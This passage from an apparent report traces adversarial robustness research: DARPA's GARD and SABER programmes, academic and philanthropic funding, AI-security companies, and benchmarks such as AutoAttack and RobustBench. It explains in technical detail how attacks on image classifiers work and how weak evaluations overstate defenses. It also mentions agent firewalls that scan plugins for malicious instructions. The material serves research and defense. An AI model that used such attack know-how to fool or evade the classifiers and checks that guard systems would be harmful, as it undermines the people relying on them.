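| Satellite photos, one alteration used on every picture | 93% | 6% | 40% | 2.6 |
| Satellite photos, one patch used on every picture | 93% | 23% | 21% | None (baseline did harm) |
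| Video, altered border covering 10% of each frame | 92% | 0% | 3% | 31 |
| Video, tiny one-step changes to frames | 92% | 0% | 79% | 1.2 |
| Radar and optical images, patch covering 5% of the optical image | 58% | 0% | 0% | None (division by zero) |

None of these tests could have reached the final DIBD target of 3 for images and 100 for video. In the fourth row, even the first-phase target of 1.3 could not be met, because the baseline already restored most of the accuracy. The third row's result depends on a few clips. Armory's developers tested on 100 videos, so 3% means three clips. The result would be 92 with one clip and 18 with five.

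The failures come from the choice of baseline as much as from the formula. Most of Armory's baseline defenses are forms of compression, which are meant to remove an attack by discarding fine detail in a picture, recording or video. They barely helped against most attacks. When a speech recognizer was attacked, compression raised the share of wrong words from 27% to 36% under one attack and from 46% to 53% under another. The 40% in the first row of the table comes from pictures altered to fool the undefended model, and an attack designed against the compression would probably have lowered it. A stronger baseline, such as adversarial training, would have made DIBD more stable and the targets even harder to reach. DFOM has neither problem and would have been the better single measure.

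The baselines also show how hard the tests were. In the simulated version of the patch attack, the patch made the detector report the attacker's chosen object 99% of the time, with or without the baseline defense. A GARD team could have made solid progress on such a scenario and still been far from 0.95. The public record does not show whether any team came close.

### After GARD

In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, announced that DARPA had given some of the program's tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon had set up CDAO in 2022 to speed up its use of AI. According to DefenseScoop, Turek said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical attacks, some of them with researchers at Google, and that CDAO could adapt the tools to military needs. He gave no accuracy figures.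 Adapting the tools was a substantial job because GARD had deliberately avoided military systems and data. The transfer, which DARPA had already planned for fiscal 2024, shows that a government office was willing to receive the tools.

DARPA's closest successor to GARD is Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA first announced the program in *Future Program* (2025), dated January 29, and invited proposals six weeks later in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025). SABER focuses more on attacks than on defenses. *HR001125S0009 SABER* describes red teams, groups that play the enemy, testing AI-enabled military systems in conditions close to real use. SABER therefore requires attacks on military systems, which GARD had excluded.

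DARPA justified the new program partly by criticizing earlier research. In *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025), it argued that most demonstrations of attacks had taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model. This applies to some of GARD's own tests, which insert patches digitally into simulated streets, although GARD had also set out to make testing more realistic. At the briefing for bidders, a year after the CDAO transfer, DARPA (2025) said that the Pentagon lacked adequate tools and techniques for AI red teams, a place to test, working procedures, and guidelines for certifying personnel.

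SABER's first contracts date from February 1, 2026. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) records $3,888,370 for the defense company BAE Systems, and GovContractFinder's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* lists another award of $4,699,075 without naming the recipient. Like GARD, SABER took about a year to go from first notice to contracts. The contracts began more than twenty months after the University of Maryland's GARD agreement ended, and they pay for a different kind of work, so SABER did not directly replace GARD's funding for university research on defenses.

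## Other funding, academic posts and companies

DARPA was the largest funder of adversarial robustness research, but Intel, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had all funded research on attacks on learning systems before the first GARD contracts began in December 2019. The European Union followed in 2022. These awards were smaller than GARD, but several went to named individuals early in their careers, so they are better evidence of when it became possible to make a career in the field.

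### From an Intel gift to a national center

In late October 2016, Georgia Tech announced a $1.5 million gift from Intel for a research center on the security of machine learning, which the university called an "emerging field". Wenke Lee, a specialist in detecting intrusions and networks of hijacked computers, led the center with three assistant professors. Six graduate students joined them, three from security and three from machine learning. One of their first projects was MLsploit, a tool meant to disguise malware automatically so that it behaves like legitimate software and gets past a learned detector.

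The center therefore began with the older security community's problems but soon took up images. In 2018 a team led by Polo Chau, one of the assistant professors, showed in its ShapeShifter project that object detectors could be fooled too. Intel and Georgia Tech won their GARD contract in 2020, and Georgia Tech described the new work as a continuation of ShapeShifter. Chau was by then an associate professor.

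NSF's main awards began in 2018. One went to MIT for *Towards Adversarially Robust Machine Learning* and ran from August 15, 2018 to July 31, 2021, according to CPS-VO, an online archive of NSF security projects. The other created the Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning, with $9.98 million over five years. CPS-VO's *End-to-End Trustworthiness of Machine-Learning Systems* dates that award from October 1, 2018 to September 30, 2023.

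Penn State led the center under Patrick McDaniel, Papernot's doctoral adviser. The other members were Dan Boneh and Percy Liang at Stanford, Kamalika Chaudhuri at UC San Diego, David Evans at Virginia, Somesh Jha at Wisconsin and Dawn Song at Berkeley. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists Penn State's share as $2,954,421. That leaves about $7 million for the other five universities, or roughly $280,000 a year each, enough for a few students and perhaps a postdoctoral researcher.

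This was a large award for NSF. According to UC San Diego's *$10M Grant from NSF Establishes Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, the agency's security program funded more than 225 new projects that year with $78.2 million. The center received about 13% of that money, and the other projects averaged about $300,000 each. The grant was also largely why the White House asked McDaniel to run a 2019 workshop on where the government should invest in AI security, according to Penn State's *Professor leads national workshop, authors cybersecurity report for White House*.

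The Center for Trustworthy Machine Learning also trained graduate students. Its *Outreach & Education* describes summer schools with short courses on topics such as attacks during training. The center's original plan also included an annual conference. McDaniel was a program chair of the first SaTML conference in February 2023, the center's last year, so SaTML may have grown out of that plan.

Only part of the $9.98 million went to adversarial robustness, because the center also studied model theft and the misuse of models that generate fake content. No public breakdown shows how much went to each topic.

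### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy became interested in adversarial robustness because it worried about advanced AI, and had little interest in spam or malware. In 2018 it recommended $100,000 for Boneh and his doctoral student Florian Tramèr at Stanford. It reasoned that research on the worst-case behavior of learned models could help ensure they do "the right thing" in new situations. It also hoped more money would move the field in a direction it liked, and called the gift a "small nudge".

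Ten larger and smaller grants followed around 2021. All but the last in the table run for three years.

| Researcher | University | Stage | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Mądry | MIT | Professor | $1,430,000 |
| Ludwig Schmidt | Washington | Early career | $730,000 |
| Wieland Brendel | Tübingen | Early career | $590,000 |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | Early career | $330,792 |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | Professor | $330,000 |
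| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon | Professor | $330,000 |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | Early career | $320,000 |
| Matthias Hein | Tübingen | Professor | $300,000 |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | Early career | $265,000 |
| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | Postdoc | $87,829 |

The grants total about $4.7 million, half of which went to the six people who did not yet have established positions. Exact dates are available for only some of the grants. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, dates Jia's grant to August 2021 in *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research*. Raghunathan's is from the same month and Xie's is from January 2021.

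This money depended on a handful of people. Catherine Olsson of Open Philanthropy investigated at least seven of the ten grants, including the largest, to Mądry. A change of staff or priorities could have ended the program quickly.

Some support continued. Open Philanthropy gave Raghunathan another $343,235 after she became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, and in 2023 it recommended $575,000 for Matthias Bethge at Tübingen. By then the field was also turning to language models, and Open Philanthropy paid $170,000 for work at Purdue on defending them.

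### The European network

The main European program is ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI. In *10 million euros of funding* (2022), ELLIS announced about €7.5 million from the EU and €2.5 million from Britain and Switzerland for 26 universities, institutes and companies. The EU budget is €7,434,058.75, according to the University of Cagliari's *ELSA Project*. CISPA, an information security research center in Saarbrücken, Germany, coordinates the network.

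ELSA started on September 1, 2022 and was to last three years, but the European Commission then added a fourth (Engel 2025, *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026*). Engel counted more than 220 papers that acknowledge the network and twelve small companies that had received €60,000 each. Fifteen more institutions joined later, bringing the total to more than 40, according to Modena ELLIS Unit's *ELSA Network Expands with Fifteen New Members*.

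The €10 million averages about €96,000 a year for each of the 26 founding members, roughly the cost of one researcher. ELSA therefore connected existing groups more than it created new ones. Its doctoral program is harder to judge, because the more than 300 applications on its topics that ELSA (2026) reports are evidence of student interest but don't show how many applicants got a place.

ELSA's scope is wider than adversarial robustness. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists ELSA's three grand challenges as "Robustness guarantees and certification", private collaborative learning, and human control. If a third of the money went to robustness, that would be about €3.3 million, less than Open Philanthropy gave in its ten grants. The share may have been smaller, since ELSA's papers cover subjects as varied as Bayesian networks and AI governance.

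### How many people the money could support

Nobody has counted the researchers in this area. Counting authors would overstate their number, because a medical-imaging specialist who adds one attack experiment to a paper would be weighted the same as someone who has worked on little else for ten years.

The grants allow a rough estimate of the number of dedicated posts. Open Philanthropy gave Xie a further $114,000 for the salaries and other costs of two graduate students. If that covered one year, each student cost $57,000. At that rate, the NSF center could have supported 35 students at a time, Open Philanthropy's ten grants about 28, and ELSA about 44 if a euro is treated as a dollar. The total is about a hundred. The true number working on robustness was surely lower, since the money also paid for professors, events and other topics.

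A hundred students each writing three papers a year would produce 300, but Carlini's list was growing by about 2,000 a year. Most of its authors must therefore have been paid from other sources, such as ordinary university budgets, general research grants or companies. None of these awards went to an organization in China, although 27% of the articles in the Emerging Technology Observatory's count have authors who work there. The funding described here is a fair record of American and European support, but a poor one for the field as a whole.

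The Intel gift, the NSF center, the Open Philanthropy grants named above and ELSA total less than $30 million. By the earlier estimate of GARD's cost, DARPA spent two to three times as much. But by 2022, researchers could apply for funding from a defense agency, a civilian science agency, a private grantmaker and the EU, which meets the diverse funding requirement in Snodin and Kinniment's test.

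Another part of their test is whether a field can expect such funding to continue, and the evidence for this is weaker. The NSF center's award ended in September 2023, GARD and most of Open Philanthropy's three-year grants ended in 2024, and ELSA ended in August 2026.

### Where the founding authors and their students went

Mądry came to the subject from another part of computer science. According to edX's *Aleksander Madry*, he earned his doctorate at MIT in 2011, spent a year at Microsoft Research, taught at EPFL in Lausanne until early 2015, and then returned to MIT as a professor. He also works on optimization and graph algorithms, which helps explain why the 2017 paper treats defense as an optimization problem.

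Schmidt and Tsipras, two of Mądry's four co-authors on that paper, were students at MIT. In 2020, while still writing a doctorate on robustness under Mądry, Tsipras won a company fellowship, recorded in Facebook Research's *Dimitris Tsipras*. About a year later he was at Stanford and Schmidt was at the University of Washington, both with Open Philanthropy grants. Their grants and Mądry's totaled $2.49 million, so 53% of the money in the table, from a program meant to build up a field, went to three of the five people who wrote one paper. The paper was very influential, but the concentration also suggests that the grantmaker did not have many established candidates in 2021.

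Raghunathan wrote her doctorate at Stanford under Liang, partly on certified defenses, went to Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher in 2021 and then became a professor at Carnegie Mellon with her own grant. Jia, another of Liang's students, went to the University of Southern California. Students could join a funded group from about 2016, and by about 2021 several people who had trained in the subject had academic positions where they could pursue it. That was seven or eight years after Szegedy and colleagues' paper, about the time it takes to finish a doctorate and a first job.

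The groups formed around a few individuals. Tübingen had Hein, Brendel and Bethge, and received a total of $1,465,000 from Open Philanthropy, slightly more than MIT. Francesco Croce, lead author on the RobustBench paper, was Hein's doctoral student at Tübingen. Tramèr moved from Stanford to a professorship at ETH Zurich, and Papernot became a professor at Toronto.

Researchers at Berkeley and Cagliari had worked on the subject before 2013 and continued afterward. Song's and David Wagner's groups carried on at Berkeley. Biggio stayed at Cagliari, while Roli later took a chair at Genoa. Cagliari and Genoa both joined ELSA, as did Pluribus One, a company that grew out of the Cagliari group. ELSA was one of the networks in which the earlier security researchers and the deep-learning researchers shared funding.

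Several of the best-known researchers left universities or never worked at one for long. Szegedy and Goodfellow were at Google when they wrote the 2014 paper. Goodfellow moved to OpenAI in 2016 and back to Google the next year. Carlini joined Google after finishing his Berkeley doctorate in 2018 and went to Anthropic in 2025. Mądry took leave from MIT in 2023 to work at OpenAI. Staff pages don't show much of this movement because they list only current staff.

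### Company teams

Companies rarely announce that they have formed a research group, so these dates are approximate. By 2016, Google and OpenAI both employed researchers who had written founding papers. Microsoft dates its AI red team to 2018. By that year, IBM had enough people working on the subject to release the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

Article counts give a rough check on the size of these efforts. Microsoft's 140 articles from 2019 to 2024 come to about 23 a year, which eight people could write at three each. The full-time group could be even smaller, because some of those articles will have only one Microsoft author among several from universities.

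Article counts also miss much of companies' influence on the subject. OpenAI is not among ETO's ten most productive companies, so it published no more articles than Nvidia, which is tenth with 32. State Grid, the Chinese electricity company, published 36, but that does not mean it has done more than either to shape the subject. Nvidia's articles average 239 citations and State Grid's average 19, and a company that tests its own products for weaknesses has good reasons not to publish what it finds.

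### Firms that sell protection

Start-ups have attracted far more money than the research programs. HiddenLayer (2026), a company in Austin, Texas, raised $100 million on September 2, 2026, which is more than the highest estimate for GARD and ten times the NSF center's award. HiddenLayer's founders knew the evasion problem first-hand because they had worked at Cylance, an antivirus company whose learned malware detector was fooled by outside researchers in 2019. However, Arghire (2026), in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*, reported that the company will spend the new money on a different problem, protecting AI coding agents as they run.

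Another company, AIR Security, announced $50 million in funding that week. It sells what it calls a firewall for AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. The product is closer to an antivirus scanner than to adversarial training. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*, explains that it checks the plugins and other add-ons an agent uses for malicious instructions, excessive permissions and compromised software.

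Large security companies started buying AI security firms in 2024. In August of that year, Cisco announced that it would acquire Robust Intelligence, which Harvard professor Yaron Singer had co-founded in 2019. The company is perhaps the clearest case of academic robustness research turning into a business. In 2025, Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, and Check Point bought Lakera, a Zurich company known for defenses against prompt injection.

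The purchases continued in 2026. In August, Anaconda, which distributes programming tools, bought Enkrypt AI, which sells security and compliance checks for AI (SecurityInfoWatch, *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform*, 2026). On November 3, CrowdStrike said it would buy Fiddler AI and Dreadnode. According to Otto (2026), in *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode*, CrowdStrike wants to monitor what AI agents do, test them before release and shut them down while they are running. The testing is closest to adversarial robustness research, since testers have to attack a system to find where it fails.

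These deals are good evidence that people with the right skills can now find work outside universities and the big AI companies, but weaker evidence of demand for robustness research, because "AI security" covers so much. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*, describes a purchase that could easily be listed as an AI-security deal. But Opaque's technology uses hardware to protect sensitive data while an AI system processes it, and a model running on that hardware would misread an altered picture as easily as it would on any other hardware. Kovacs (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, counted 37 security deals in October 2026 alone, so a few purchases of AI-security firms in a year are a small part of the industry's deals.

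## Shared attack software and the RobustBench leaderboard

Grants and jobs allowed more people to work on adversarial robustness, but researchers had no agreed way to compare defenses until 2020, more than six years after Szegedy and colleagues' paper. They tried shared attack code, public test models and two competitions before settling on AutoAttack and the RobustBench ranking, both of which date from that year. The best score on RobustBench's largest list rose from 65.87% in 2020 to 73.71% in 2024, and no newer model had beaten it by mid-2026.

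### Attack code that anyone could run

The first attempt at shared attack software was CleverHans, a free library of attacks that appeared in 2016. If every team writes its own attack code, high accuracy may mean that the model is robust or that the code is weak, as Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2016) explained in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, which they updated as the library grew. CleverHans gave everyone the same code, with eleven attacks by version 2.1.0. The developers raised the first part of the version number whenever a bug fix changed any benchmark result, so that readers would know which published figures they could still compare.

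The developers overstated what a benchmark could show when they wrote that "a high accuracy on a benchmark corresponds to a robust model". Users still chose the attack and its settings, so high accuracy could simply mean that the attack was weak, even if it was implemented correctly. The developers' sample sentence for reporting results gives 97.9% accuracy against the fast gradient sign method, an attack that defensive distillation had withstood before stronger attacks broke that defense.

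Rauber, Brendel and Bethge complained in *Foolbox* (2017) that most attack code was either unavailable or tied to one programming framework. Their library worked with several frameworks and included more than 15 attacks. It also measured robustness differently, automatically adjusting each attack's settings to find the smallest change to each picture that would fool the model. Researchers then averaged the size of these changes over all the pictures.

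Average distance and robust accuracy can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose fooling model A takes a change of 0.02 on half the pictures and 0.10 on the other half, while fooling model B takes 0.05 on every picture. Model A has the larger average distance, 0.06 against 0.05. But if changes are limited to 0.03, model A can be fooled on half the pictures and model B on none, so B has the higher robust accuracy. Researchers using the same attack code could therefore rank the two models differently if they used different measures.

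Rauber and colleagues also warned that attacks sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to robustness. They advised running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change to the input that fooled the model. Later benchmarks followed that rule. Neither library supplied a list of defended models or their scores.

### Public models and two competitions

Mądry and colleagues' public models gave researchers a common target for testing new attacks. Croce and colleagues report that testing on these models, and on those from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), became common practice. But two models per dataset are a small sample, and repeated testing encourages attacks that work on those models in particular. By 2021 the three best attacks on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model gave results within 0.07 percentage points of one another, so testing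 on it could no longer distinguish a good attack from a slightly better one.

Competitions collected new attacks and defenses at the same time. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the one Google Brain organized for NeurIPS 2017. It received 107 defenses, 91 attacks that could cause any error and 65 that had to produce a particular wrong class. The organizers ran the attacks on 5,000 unpublished pictures with perturbation bounds between 4/255 and 16/255, then ran every defense on the results. The attackers could not query the defenses, so they had to produce pictures that would fool most models.

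The organizers scored each defense by its average accuracy over all the attacks. Judging from the published scores, the average covered 145 attacks, so a defense that failed completely against one of them lost only about 0.7 points. The winning team, from Tsinghua University, trained a network to remove adversarial changes before classification. Its defense averaged 95.3% accuracy, but only 11.8% against the attack that worked best on it. The team in 24th place had the highest worst-case score, 53.6%.

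The baseline defense, from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), did worse still. Its developers published the model after the first round, so competitors could attack it with full knowledge. It finished with an average of 77.3% and a worst case of 1.9%. The averages therefore mostly measured defenses against attackers who knew nothing about them.

The NeurIPS 2018 competition, described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2018), let attackers send each model up to 1,000 altered versions of a picture and see the class it chose. A defense's score was the median, across pictures, of the smallest change that any of the five best attacks needed to fool it, so one strong attack was enough to expose a weak defense. Models had to give the same answer to the same picture every time, and finalists had to publish their code.

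More than 60 teams entered, according to *Guessing Smart* (2018), a paper on the attack that came second in the targeted track. Most of the top defenses used variations of ensemble adversarial training, and denoisers like the previous winner were "notably absent". The winning defense came from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, and attackers needed changes about 11% larger to fool it than to fool the runner-up.

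The organizers justified the 2018 contest partly by saying they knew of no significant progress on complex visual tasks such as object recognition, despite rapid growth in research. They counted 11 papers on adversarial examples in 2014 and 612 in 2017, a 55-fold rise, while papers on deep neural networks rose nine-fold. The contest closed after recording the best defenses of November 2018, so it could not track later progress. Its attackers also saw only the class the model chose, far less than a white-box attacker sees.

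The website robust-ml.org, which had no closing date, listed defenses with their claimed robustness and let outsiders submit evaluations of them. But nobody ran a standard attack on each entry, and Croce and colleagues found that outside evaluations arrived too rarely to keep the site up to date. A benchmark called DEEPSEC ran standard attacks on many defenses, but like the 2017 contest, it reported averages even though the worst case mattered.

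### How AutoAttack works

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) wanted a test that needed no tuning and gave the same result whoever ran it. They began with PGD, the most popular attack, and found two common reasons for its failures.

One weakness of PGD was its fixed step size. Its replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε, long enough to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other. At set checkpoints it checks whether at least three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss and whether the best result is still improving. If either check fails, it usually halves the step and restarts from the best image found so far. In a run of 100 steps, the first checkpoints come after 22, 41 and 57 steps, and later ones come closer together, so the attack searches widely at first and then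 narrowly.

The other reason was the usual loss, cross-entropy, whose gradient can round to zero when a network's raw scores are very large, as it had with defensive distillation. Croce and Hein proposed the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_y is the raw score of the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest scores. It rises above zero once a wrong class has the highest score. If the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2, the ratio is −4/8, or −0.5. If a defender multiplies every score by 100, it is still −0.5, so inflated scores do not hide the gradient.

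Changing the loss strengthened the attack more than changing the step size did. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best version of plain PGD with cross-entropy. Auto-PGD lowered it to 54.00% with the same loss and to 48.53% with the new loss.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in order, and each attack after the first works only on the pictures that survived the earlier ones:

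1. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy takes 100 steps to find any wrong answer.
2. Auto-PGD with a targeted form of the new loss aims at nine wrong classes in turn. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, that is every wrong class.
3. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, looks for the smallest change that produces an error. It succeeds if that change is within the bound.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It makes random changes to square patches of the picture, keeps those that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

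A picture counts toward robust accuracy only if it survives all four attacks. The results for two CIFAR-10 models show why a set of attacks works better than a single one. Mądry and colleagues' model classified 8,714 of 10,000 clean pictures correctly. The first attack reduced that to 4,475, and the other three removed only 71 more. On a model by Atzmon and colleagues, the first attack barely worked, leaving 7,967 of 8,130, but the other three reduced that to 4,022.

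Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 models from recent conference papers, none of which had random components. It gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one model, where the two figures differed by 0.03 points. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight of those. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models tested at ε = 8/255, the one with the highest published accuracy fell from 68.7% to 36.45% and ranked 17th. Mądry and colleagues' older model fell only from 47.04% to 44.04% and ranked tenth.

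Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test" for a new defense, not as the ultimate attack. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* gives a reason for that caution, which is that there are often thousands of ways to make any fixed attack fail without making the model robust.

### RobustBench and its three restrictions

RobustBench, which Croce and colleagues opened in October 2020, applies AutoAttack to every model on its lists. Its maintainers rerun the tests and ask for a public paper and the trained model. They mark an entry as unverified if the submitters ran AutoAttack but did not share the model. By the time the NeurIPS version of the RobustBench paper appeared in 2021, the project had more than 120 evaluations and offered more than 80 models for download, which researchers could load with two lines of code each.

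The maintainers accept only models that AutoAttack can test fairly, which led to three restrictions:

- The model must in general have gradients that are not zero. Some defenses round pixel values to a few levels, for example, so a tiny change in a pixel has no effect until it suddenly has a large one. Gradient attacks then have no direction to follow, and attacks without gradients are usually weaker.
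- The model must give the same answer every time. If it adds random noise, an attack may succeed on one run and fail on the next, which makes robust accuracy itself harder to define. Averaging over many runs helps, but not always enough.
- The model must not solve an optimization problem each time it classifies a picture. An attacker would have to compute gradients through the whole procedure, which is very difficult or extremely expensive.

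Croce and colleagues had found that defenses breaking these rules often stopped the standard attacks without becoming much more robust. But the rules also exclude randomized smoothing, which breaks the second one even though Cohen and colleagues had proved that its protection is real. The RobustBench maintainers name that work as an exception to the pattern. They admitted that the restrictions could bias the ranking, and promised to lift them if reliable standard tests for the excluded defenses appeared.

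AutoAttack can overestimate the robustness of even permitted models, so the software gives a warning when Square Attack lowers the accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished. An attack that can't use gradients should rarely do better than one that can. This happened with a 2020 model by Xiao and colleagues, whose accuracy fell from a published 52.4% to 18.50% under AutoAttack and then to 7.40% when testers ran Square Attack with 30 attempts. RobustBench therefore lists each model's AutoAttack score and the lowest accuracy anyone has found, and ranks models by the second.

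### The CIFAR-10 record

The largest list covers CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. RobustBench listed the following figures on April 2, 2026, for models that set or extended the record. Each robust accuracy is the lowest that anyone has found for that model.

| Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 87.14% | 44.04% | Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training |
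| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% | Extra unlabeled pictures |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% | Extra pictures and a larger network |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% | Extra pictures and better data augmentation |
| 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic pictures |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic pictures |

All these figures come from the same test, so the progress is real. The last model scores nearly 30 points higher than the first, and clean accuracy also rose. The gains came mostly from more training data and larger networks, while the basic method remained adversarial training. Progress slowed from about 6.5 points a year between mid-2017 and October 2020 to just over 2 points a year between then and April 2024.

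The 2024 record of 73.71% still stood in April 2026, and a June paper, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), also ranks that model first. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) instead puts MeanSparse first, with 75.28%, because it ranks models by the AutoAttack score alone. MeanSparse adds a filtering step to the 2024 record holder, which seems to gain 1.57 points. But when testers adapted Auto-PGD to that step, accuracy fell to 73.10%, slightly below that of the model without it.

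When Bunzel collected the models in July 2026, the leaderboard had 98 defended entries, none newer than 2024. Yet Waseda University's list was gaining about 240 papers a month over the same period. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether researchers stopped submitting, maintainers stopped adding models, or nobody produced a better one. The computation needed for another improvement is probably part of the reason, because the 2024 model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train.

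AutoAttack is still widely used. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes it as "widely considered" the most reliable benchmark. The paper's results show why researchers still need one, since weaker attacks overstate robustness. An ordinary adversarially trained network has 60.12% accuracy against the fast gradient sign method, 51.58% against 20 steps of PGD and 48.18% against AutoAttack.

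In November 2026, *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* reported AutoAttack scores next to those from a second strong attack. Its own method scored 50.45% and 50.44% on the two. FAB and Square Attack found no adversarial examples that the two versions of Auto-PGD had missed. On ordinary adversarially trained models, then, FAB and Square Attack mainly serve as a check for gradient masking.

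### Why scores may level off near 90%

The 2024 record came from a study of how far the approach could go. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures of varying quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack. With perfect synthetic pictures, the main formula reduces to

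L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training pictures, and A, B, E, α and β are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains. Worse pictures raise both E and B.

The formula implied that the previous record holder was too large for the computing power used to train it, and that a smaller network trained on more images would do better. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights instead of 267 million, using the same amount of computing power, and it scored 71.59% against the older model's 70.69%. With more computing power for training, they set a record of 73.71%.

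They also used the formula to predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and perfect synthetic images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times what the record model needed. That would occupy 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024 for about 3,000 years. These predictions extrapolate far beyond the experiments, which covered one family of networks and one dataset, so they describe the limit of this training recipe better than the limit of all possible defenses.

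To find out where the remaining 10% came from, three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 classified the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the record model. Average human accuracy was 90.46%, close to the predicted limit, assuming that people would classify the other 7,371 correctly. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed their original class. A picture counted as valid if two of the four classifiers named its original class or one person did so with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid pictures, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class.

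RobustBench's maintainers chose bounds small enough that a picture's true class should not change, but some attacks within those bounds do change it. An attacker can make an ordinary network err with meaningless changes. A robust network ignores most of those, so the successful attacks are increasingly ones that, for example, make a horse look like another animal. Without the pictures made invalid this way, the record model would score 7,371 out of 9,273, or 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy would rise to 96.46%.

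The human figure is less reliable than the match suggests. Three people took part, all from the team whose theory the result supported. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the 2,629 pictures before any alteration, so some of their errors came from the blurry 32-by-32 photographs rather than the attack. The attack targeted the network, so the figure doesn't measure how well people would do against pictures designed to fool them. The 727 invalid pictures are better evidence than the 90.46%, because they show directly that the benchmark sometimes marks a reasonable answer as wrong.

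Invalid pictures can't explain most of the gap, however, since 1,902 of the 2,629 failures were on pictures judged valid. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, found a larger difference between networks and people. They generated pictures that a network assigned to a class with more than 90% confidence and measured how many independent directions those pictures could vary in. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, they could vary in about 3,060 of 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of the class, so the network confidently classifies a huge number of noise-like images as cats, for example. Across 18 networks, the pictures varied in fewer directions when robust accuracy was higher, but even the most robust network remained far from human perception.

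### What the ranking did for the field, and its narrow scope

RobustBench let researchers compare new and older work on a common scale, which the competitions could not do. Readers could now tell when a new paper compared itself with a weak baseline. The shared models also made new kinds of study easy. Croce and colleagues used them to show that robust models are usually underconfident. The gap between the models' confidence and their accuracy averaged 21%, compared with 4% for an ordinary model, and most of the papers that introduced the models did not measure it.

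The ranking concentrated attention on defending classifiers of small pictures against ℓ∞ changes, though. Bunzel counted 186 robust models on RobustBench's four lists for adversarial attacks. Of these, 156 classify the 32-by-32 pictures of CIFAR-10 or the similar CIFAR-100, and 166 defend against ℓ∞ changes. In 2021 Croce and colleagues named printed patches and the ℓ1 rule, which limits the total change, as candidates for new lists, but neither had one by July 2026. The project's models still help people who study other rules. For example, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) used two of its undefended networks. GARD's testbed was broader but produced no public ranking.

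RobustBench also understates how much clean accuracy defended models lose. Its list includes one undefended CIFAR-10 model, with 94.78% clean accuracy, so the record model's 93.68% looks like a loss of about one point. Bunzel compared the defended models with the best ordinary classifiers, which reach 99.50%. By that measure, the record model loses nearly six points and the average defended model on the list loses 12. Part of this gap exists because the best classifiers use different designs. Compared with ordinary models of the same or a similar design, defended models lost 7.6 points on average, although more than half of these comparisons used a similar design because no figure existed for the exact one.

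Croce and colleagues acknowledged from the start that a good score does not make a model safe to deploy. Still, a narrow shared test was probably more useful in 2020 than a broad one that nobody could standardize, because published accuracies were wrong by tens of percentage points even on the narrow problem.

### A common vocabulary

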